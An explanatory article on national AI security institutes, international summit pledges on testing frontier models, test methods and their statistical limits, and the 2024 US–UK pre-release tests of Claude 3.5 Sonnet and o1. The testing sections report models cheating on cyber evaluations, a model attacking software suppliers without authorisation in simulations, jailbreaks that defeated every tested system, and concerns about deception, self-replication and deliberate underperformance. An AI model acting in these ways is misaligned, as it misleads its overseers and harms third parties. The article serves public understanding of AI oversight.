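# International dialogue on AI security risks and government testing of frontier models

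## National AI institutes and how they test models

Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. Governments also discuss those dangers at summits, through a network of the institutes and, since September 2026, in a dialogue between the United States and China. Most of the testing depends on voluntary access, which a company may lawfully refuse or withdraw.

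A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Such a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Testers have to guess which unfinished models will qualify as frontier models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute said it used the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

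Governments worry that a model might give attackers hacking or weapons skills they lack. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, meaning those suited to someone with one to three years of experience, in late 2023 and half of them two years later. The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a feasible protocol used to require training, though a protocol is still some way short of a weapon.

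Loss of human control is a different sort of risk because it does not require a malicious user. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed the abilities that would matter in a model: deceiving human operators, copying itself without help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. A ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, kept the subject in scope by warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

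### The British and American institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The institute (UK AISI from here on), now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. One reason to put such a body inside government is that testing whether a model helps with a weapon requires sensitive knowledge of weapons, which most private testers don't have.

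On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, focused on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 plan had included bias among the harms to study, so the 2025 change narrowed the institute's remit slightly. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, still included manipulation by AI and systems acting without meaningful human oversight.

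The American counterpart began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing. The official statement in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) criticised "censorship and regulations" in the name of security. By 12 October 2026, the date of Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred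 term for AI in general, not a description of how capable the models are.

The American mandate changed more than the British one. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the centre to unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of control, although NIST has since issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The centre also assesses foreign adversaries' models and defends American companies against what it considers burdensome regulation abroad. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure.

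Neither institute licenses or approves models. The UK government stated at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and voluntary standards. The reasons for this limited role are scientific as well as political. After a year of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute judged the science too young for a test to certify anything.

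### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The simplest form is a set of questions. UK AISI's chemistry and biology sets each contain over 280 open-ended questions, and a second model marks the answers against experts' criteria. For hacking, testers usually run the model as an agent, a system that uses software tools and works through many steps unaided. They hide a short piece of text, a "flag", in a target computer and see whether the agent can reach it. A cyber range extends the exercise to a whole simulated network. Experts also probe models by hand. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools, as in the virus experiment above. This method is still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on draft guidance for it until 22 February 2027.

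Safeguard evaluations measure how well a developer's protections stop misuse. These protections include training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations as they happen and, as the AI Security Institute describes, reserving more powerful versions for vetted users. Testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets forbidden answers out of the model. By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests for every system it had tested. Because a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish between systems that all fail, the institute measures how much effort it takes to break each one. Breaking one model's protections against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time, while another leading model released six months later took over seven hours.

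The remaining kind of test examines what a model does unprompted. Testers build a situation in which the model could misbehave, give it an ordinary task, and watch what it does. A model may be able to misbehave without being inclined to. On UK AISI's tests of the skills that self-replication requires, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, yet the institute had seen no model try to replicate without instruction. Later tests did find misbehaviour. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did. Cheating also makes capability scores less reliable, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it could have worked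 it out.

### Levels of access

How much these tests can reveal depends on what the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They call access black-box when testers see only inputs and outputs, grey-box when testers see some of the model's internals, and white-box when testers see all of them. The table breaks these down further.

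| What the tester has | What it lets the tester learn |
|---|---|
| The public interface, after release | How the product behaves for customers. Safeguards can hide abilities, and limits on use may prevent enough repeats. |
| A private interface, before release | Dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, while the developer can still act on them. |
| A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, with filters off | The ability underneath the safeguards, and so how much the safeguards hold back. |
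| The reasoning text that a model writes on its way to an answer | Whether a failure came from inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. |
| Internal documents: safeguard designs, the developer's own results | Where weaknesses are likely, and whether the company's claims hold up. |
| Partial internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise scores from the same number of runs. |
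| The weights, or tools that give equivalent control | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and whether internal activity carries signs of deception. |

Most outside testers get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but the two institutes have sometimes had much more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them versions of its Claude models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the live scores of its misuse filters. With these versions, a tester can develop an attack on the unprotected model, then add the defences one at a time to see which of them stops it.

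Even so, the weights normally stay with the company. UK AISI reaches closed models through an interface and, by its own account, often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on a particular task). Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them. Companies limit deep access because it could expose trade secrets or help someone defeat the safeguards, and because it takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures from other industries would probably address most of these concerns.

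Reasoning text is easier to share than model weights, but it may become less useful over time. The AI Security Institute expects that more capable models might do harder work while writing down fewer of the steps, which would leave testers with less to read.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can do so, but a failure may be due to either the model or the testers, who may have chosen a poor prompt, provided the wrong tools or stopped too early. Testers try to rule out such mistakes through elicitation, which means improving the prompts and tools and making repeated attempts. These faults are common enough to need checking for. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found problems including refusals and malfunctioning tools, according to the institute's *Assuring agent safety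 evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

Stopping too early has become the more serious fault. Testers cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because tokens cost money. The cap used to matter little, since older models got stuck and extra budget bought nothing, as the AI Security Institute noted in March 2026. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measured the difference on narrow hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could handle tasks that take a human expert about two hours, at an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens the figure was 14 hours. As long as the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound. (It does not always climb. On a set of healthcare questions every model levelled off within its usual budget.)

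A test can also become too easy to measure the limits of a model's ability. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two new models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, which take an expert 12 hours.

The bound is a minimum for performance on the test, not for danger in the world. A simulated network may be easier than a real one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that controlled tests do not assess real-world risk. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the tasks they later count, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

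Chance makes the bound looser still. Suppose that a model succeeds at some dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. To find the highest success rate that ten failures leave open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

A model that has failed a task ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. Lowering that limit to below 10% takes 29 failures without a success, and lowering it to below 1% takes 299. UK AISI normally repeated each task ten times for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An average over a whole set of tasks is less uncertain, but it helps little if the concern is one particular task.

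Now consider someone who wants to misuse the model and can keep trying. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in twenty is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878

or about 88%. The same model would fail all ten of a tester's attempts with probability 0.9^10, about 35%. Roughly one time in three, then, the tester would record a clean sheet for a model that gives a patient attacker what they want nearly nine times in ten.

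Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is only approximately true in practice. A model may fail ten times for the same reason, such as a badly worded prompt. Those ten failures then provide little more evidence than one, and a better prompt could change the result completely. The attacker also has to recognise a successful attempt, which is easy for a break-in but much harder for a laboratory protocol.

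Short access windows matter because more attempts, larger budgets and better elicitation all take more time. A suite of 80 hacking tasks needs 800 runs at ten attempts each, and nearly 24,000 at 299. Computers can do many runs in parallel if the developer's interface allows it, but people have to do the elicitation. UK AISI once spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a single model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute allowed one to two weeks for even a light automated test, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks more for the deepest kind of expert testing. Yet Charnock and colleagues point out that it had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testing for so short a time can find a danger that is easy to detect, but can do little to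 show that a danger is absent.

The UK AI Security Institute tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting its reports before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier version of the model, which the developer could share sooner. The institute says it is an open scientific question how closely that version would have to resemble the finished one.

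## Summits and company pledges on government testing, 2023 to 2026

The British government was the first to get developers to agree to testing before release. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let British officials test new models before their public release. When Sunak announced the deal in June, he described it more loosely, saying the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

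Officials spent the following weeks working out what that meant. The government asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, since other governments could then ask for the same, and Britain dropped the request. The two sides settled on testing through the companies' own servers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, because some researchers feared that a company that could see them could adjust its model to pass. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, for example, they could ask about a harmless one. TIME reports that officials thought it very important not to antagonise the companies. That made Britain unlikely to complain in public if a company let it down.

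### Promises at the White House, Bletchley and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the testing pledge as "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", done partly by independent experts. Those experts did not have to come from a government, so a company could meet the pledge by hiring a private contractor.

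The commitments were also narrow in scope. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out, so a company would not have to test a model that only equalled its best rival's. The September version instead compared a new model with the same company's previous best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Neither version included a penalty or a way to check compliance. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

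Governments took on a role in testing frontier models at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk but took no part in the separate statement on testing, which the leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed with the main Western developers on the second day. In that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", both before and after release. They also said they "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where safe. The companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models, but did not undertake in the statement to hand any model to a government.

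British ministers described the outcome in stronger terms than the published statement did. A UK government press release (2023) announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". A week later, ministers told Parliament that Britain had welcomed company commitments to work with its new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The companies may well have made these commitments at the summit, but the published statement doesn't include them, so it was hard to say a few months later whether anyone had broken a promise.

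The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most detailed pledge of the series, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted them on the opening day, including Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit that defined the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explained what the company would do as risks approached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the model's risks below the thresholds.

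The Seoul pledge on government testing is weaker than its reputation. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, calls the commitments "voluntary". Companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations, which may include evaluations by their home governments. They should also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, a provision that a company could satisfy by announcing that no government had taken part.

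A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google is the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company. So although Britain co-hosted the summit, companies promised to explain its part in their testing but did not promise it access.

In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the Bletchley testing statement affirmed that they would coordinate their scientific work. A network of national institutes followed. China did not sign the Seoul summit's main declaration, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, though it signed again in Paris.

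### From safety to investment and adoption

The summits' names roughly reflect how the agenda changed. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, and Seoul hosted what was simply called the AI Seoul Summit. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later.

In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron presented France as Europe's leader in AI and promised massive investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The final statement, as published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI and focuses on making the technology inclusive and sustainable. About 60 governments and organisations signed it. It is a political declaration with no legal force and gives governments no new testing rights.

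Several things pushed the Paris summit's focus away from catastrophic risk. A host country wants investment, and a summit about catastrophe is a poor way to attract it. The United States had also changed government three weeks earlier, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Some people had disliked the old agenda all along. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it a missed opportunity.

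Britain and the United States both refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson, quoted by the Law Gazette, complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Britain said it agreed with much of the rest and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The United States gave no formal reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that it objected to international regulation itself. If so, a statement strong enough to satisfy Britain would have been even less acceptable to the United States.

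At the New Delhi summit, the United States and Britain both joined a non-binding declaration concerned mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. Companies voluntarily committed to share aggregated data on how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages. Their commitments there did not include giving governments access to models before release.

The change of agenda had a practical downside, because Paris was also the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by then or soon after. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still published no framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published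 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Access to models in 2024

In April 2024, Politico reported that British officials were not getting the models they expected. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, but three had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which left Google DeepMind as the only one that had given access.

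Meta argued that Britain was the wrong government to be asking. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. This is consistent with the Bletchley statement, in which governments took responsibility for models developed in their own countries, but not with what ministers had told Parliament. Both sides could therefore claim to be keeping to what had been agreed, and the lack of a precise public text helped the companies.

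In May 2024 a committee of British MPs asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release and those it had been unable to obtain. The committee said the government should name any developer that had refused access and give that developer's reasons, as Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports. It also wanted to know whether developers had declined to make changes that the testers asked for. The government replied in January 2025 that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The government also said that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would define its role, though the institute would still lead voluntary collaboration.

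The institute's access to models had improved by January 2025. TIME counted 16 models that it had tested by then, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the companies that Politico had found to be falling short in April 2024 were therefore cooperating by the end of that year. Nobody outside the institute could say how many other models it had requested but not received.

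### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been the only company in good standing in April 2024, but on 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any safety information. The model was probably among the most capable available at the time, and Google soon offered it to all its free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run its safety tests. She said Google would publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, when the model went into full production.

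Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not answered when reporters asked whether the British or American institute had received the model for testing. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document reporting that the model had made significant, though not yet dangerous, progress in areas including hacking. This document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, found no names in Google's later technical reports either, according to its *Open Letter Background Information*.

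The British government did not press the matter in public. In July 2025 an MP asked ministers whether they thought Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a new framework Google had published. The exchange, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), contains no assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

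On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates. Google DeepMind rejected the charge, telling Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". However, TIME reported that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it.

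Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on the provision. The text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so internally. Giving UK AISI the model late was not in itself a breach, because the text doesn't require access for the British government. PauseAI itself accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the risk-assessment provision. The case against Google is much stronger on the duty to explain how governments take part in testing. Google avoided that question in April and answered it in late August, after a press inquiry and a letter from Parliament. The provision sets no deadline, so Google has a technical defence, but an explanation five months after release is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

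Google fell short of the standard that ministers had announced after Bletchley, which was testing before deployment. It was also treating a model that hundreds of millions of people could use as not yet deployed. A promise to do something before deployment does very little to constrain a company that can choose when its obligations begin.

Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. TIME noted that xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had come 22 days late. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI said it had singled out Google because Google DeepMind was close by.

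Google gave UK AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. This is known from a parliamentary question in January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it receives, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

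### Scoring the companies

The most systematic check on the pledges covers the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

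The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft.

Even the 53% average is somewhat inflated. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no products that generate either. Without the four labelling indicators, the average would be below 50%.

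Sharing information with government was one of the areas where companies scored worst. Only two of the 16 companies (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point, through agreements they had signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through it.

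These figures measure what companies disclose, which can differ considerably from what they do. Google scored zero on sharing with government although it had let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra before release, because this became public only in January 2025, after the study's cut-off. The scores can also overstate what companies did, since OpenAI and Anthropic got their point for agreements that permitted testing, regardless of how much testing followed. Nor can the study show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior, since a company may have tested its models anyway. It does show that, for 14 of the 16 companies, the public could not have confirmed from anything the company had published that it shared such information with a government.

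MIT Technology Review got similar results when it contacted the seven original signatories directly a year after the pledge. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers showed evidence of work on testing by simulated attack and on labelling AI-generated content, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting.

Some companies have kept the promise of 2023 for some models. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though that total includes tests after release. Companies renewed the promise in the United States through a voluntary accord in September 2026. In Britain it still depends on companies' goodwill, and only legislation could change this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out. The Labour Party promised binding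 rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In February 2025, TIME noted reports that the government had delayed these rules as it sought to align itself with the Trump administration.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The summits are by invitation, and many countries have had little say in them. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two bodies open to its whole membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. Its job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss that report and compare their approaches. Both cover only non-military uses.

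The Assembly's resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. It provided for a co-chairs' summary from the Geneva meeting. Negotiations on non-binding "common understandings" would come only with the New York meeting.

Neither body tests models, because the Assembly gave them no mandate to do so. The panel reviews other people's research and depends on published evidence, much like the British MPs who asked which models their government had been able to test. It has no testing laboratory or agreements with developers, and no company is required to give it access to a model.

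## American and British tests with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published their first detailed results from testing frontier models before release. The models were OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes worked under agreements that governments and companies had signed earlier that year. The terms of those agreements are only partly public.

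### The agreements of 2024

On 1 April 2024 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists that the two countries' AI safety institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to testing, explore staff exchanges, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The joint test was a modest target, since testing a public model doesn't require a company's permission. The institutes would also share information, subject to national law and contracts, so a company could limit what one institute told the other by including a confidentiality clause in its own agreement.

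On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became CAISI in 2025) announced a memorandum with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. US AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

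*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement does not include their text, so it leaves open what counts as a major model, how long before release access must begin, and whether a company can object to publication. Similar gaps in the Seoul commitments later mattered in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

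The companies probably had motives besides goodwill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a contested AI bill in California. A company that already lets the government test its models can argue more convincingly against mandatory testing.

### How the institutes ran the tests

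Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. In both cases the institutes gave the company their findings before the release, so only the company could act on them before the model came out. Both reports describe the testers' time only as "a limited period of access", without giving the number of days.

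US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their joint technical report on Sonnet that staff did their elicitation on practice tasks before running the tasks that counted. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and helped each other interpret the results.

For most tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent in a simple loop. Their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with its next command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model submitted an answer or reached the step limit.

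The institutes compared each new model with models that were already public. They compared Sonnet with its predecessor from June 2024 and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to this list. The reasoning is that if people have used a similar model for months, its effects give some idea of what to expect from the new one. This is sensible when testers have little time, but it measures only the change from recent models, and a series of small changes could still add up to a dangerous model.

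The table gives the main scores. The hacking rows show the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. This measure, known as Pass@10, is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
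| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(The reports contain two slips. The Sonnet report's summary gives 48% where its detailed results give 46%, and the o1 report's summary credits o1 with 46% on apprentice-level hacking where its results section gives 36%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%.)

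### Hacking

The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each challenge comes with the fastest human team's solving time, which ranges from two minutes to about 25 hours. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt.

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18, while the best comparison models solved 14. o1's lead rests on a handful of cryptography tasks, but it was probably real despite a published margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. That margin mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the set, and every model faced the same tasks. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that no other model could. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts and another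 only once. In both reports, no model solved any challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

UK AISI used 47 challenges. It took 15 from a student competition and had experts write the other 32 privately, partly so that the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Experts then rated the difficulty of each challenge. Some of the published percentages are based on very few tasks. The Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four. For o1 the gap was also about one task, but in the other direction. The suite had few tasks above apprentice level and none at the level of state hackers.

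British experts also went back to three tasks that Sonnet had failed and offered it help, because a real attacker would work alongside the model. The help made little difference. On one task they gave it the correct strategy and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. On another it found every device on the network and made a correct plan, but could not carry it out. These failures are better evidence of a real limit than a low automatic score, since they rule out that the model merely needed a hint.

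The evidence on o1's limits was weaker. Halving the number of messages lowered the upgraded Sonnet's Cybench score by less than one percentage point, which suggests that it had nearly reached its limit, but o1 was still solving additional challenges late in its runs, after the other models had levelled off. In the joint report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), UK AISI stated that it could not assess the ceiling of the model's abilities in the time available. American cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of o1's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were, but the published report does not include those opinions.

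### Biology

US AISI tested the models' biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The institute used five of the eight categories, or 1,166 questions. They cover DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning (copying and recombining pieces of DNA), laboratory protocols, and reading figures and tables in research papers. Experts with PhD-level training had answered the same questions, which gave a human baseline. For the sequence and cloning questions, where the experts had used software, the institute gave the models a programming tool with standard biology packages.

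With those tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on tables, and was significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. o1 came close to the experts on sequences and also matched them on tables. On cloning, it fell short with a single answer but reached the expert level when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. Giving a model ordinary software or asking it more than once could therefore change how it compared with human experts, and a test that did neither would have understated what a user could get.

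Multiple choice may have exaggerated the models' knowledge, because a model can sometimes rule out the wrong options without knowing the right one. To check, the institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 and the comparison models had to answer without options. Scores generally fell, partly because the marking was strict. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

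All these questions concern ordinary laboratory work, and none tests knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real-world risk. UK AISI also tested biology, but both reports state that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and neither gives a reason. The most likely reason is that publishing how much a model helps with dangerous pathogens would help someone choose a model and a method. Withholding the findings is easy to defend, but it prevents outsiders from checking the tests most relevant to the danger that worries governments most.

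### Software and AI development

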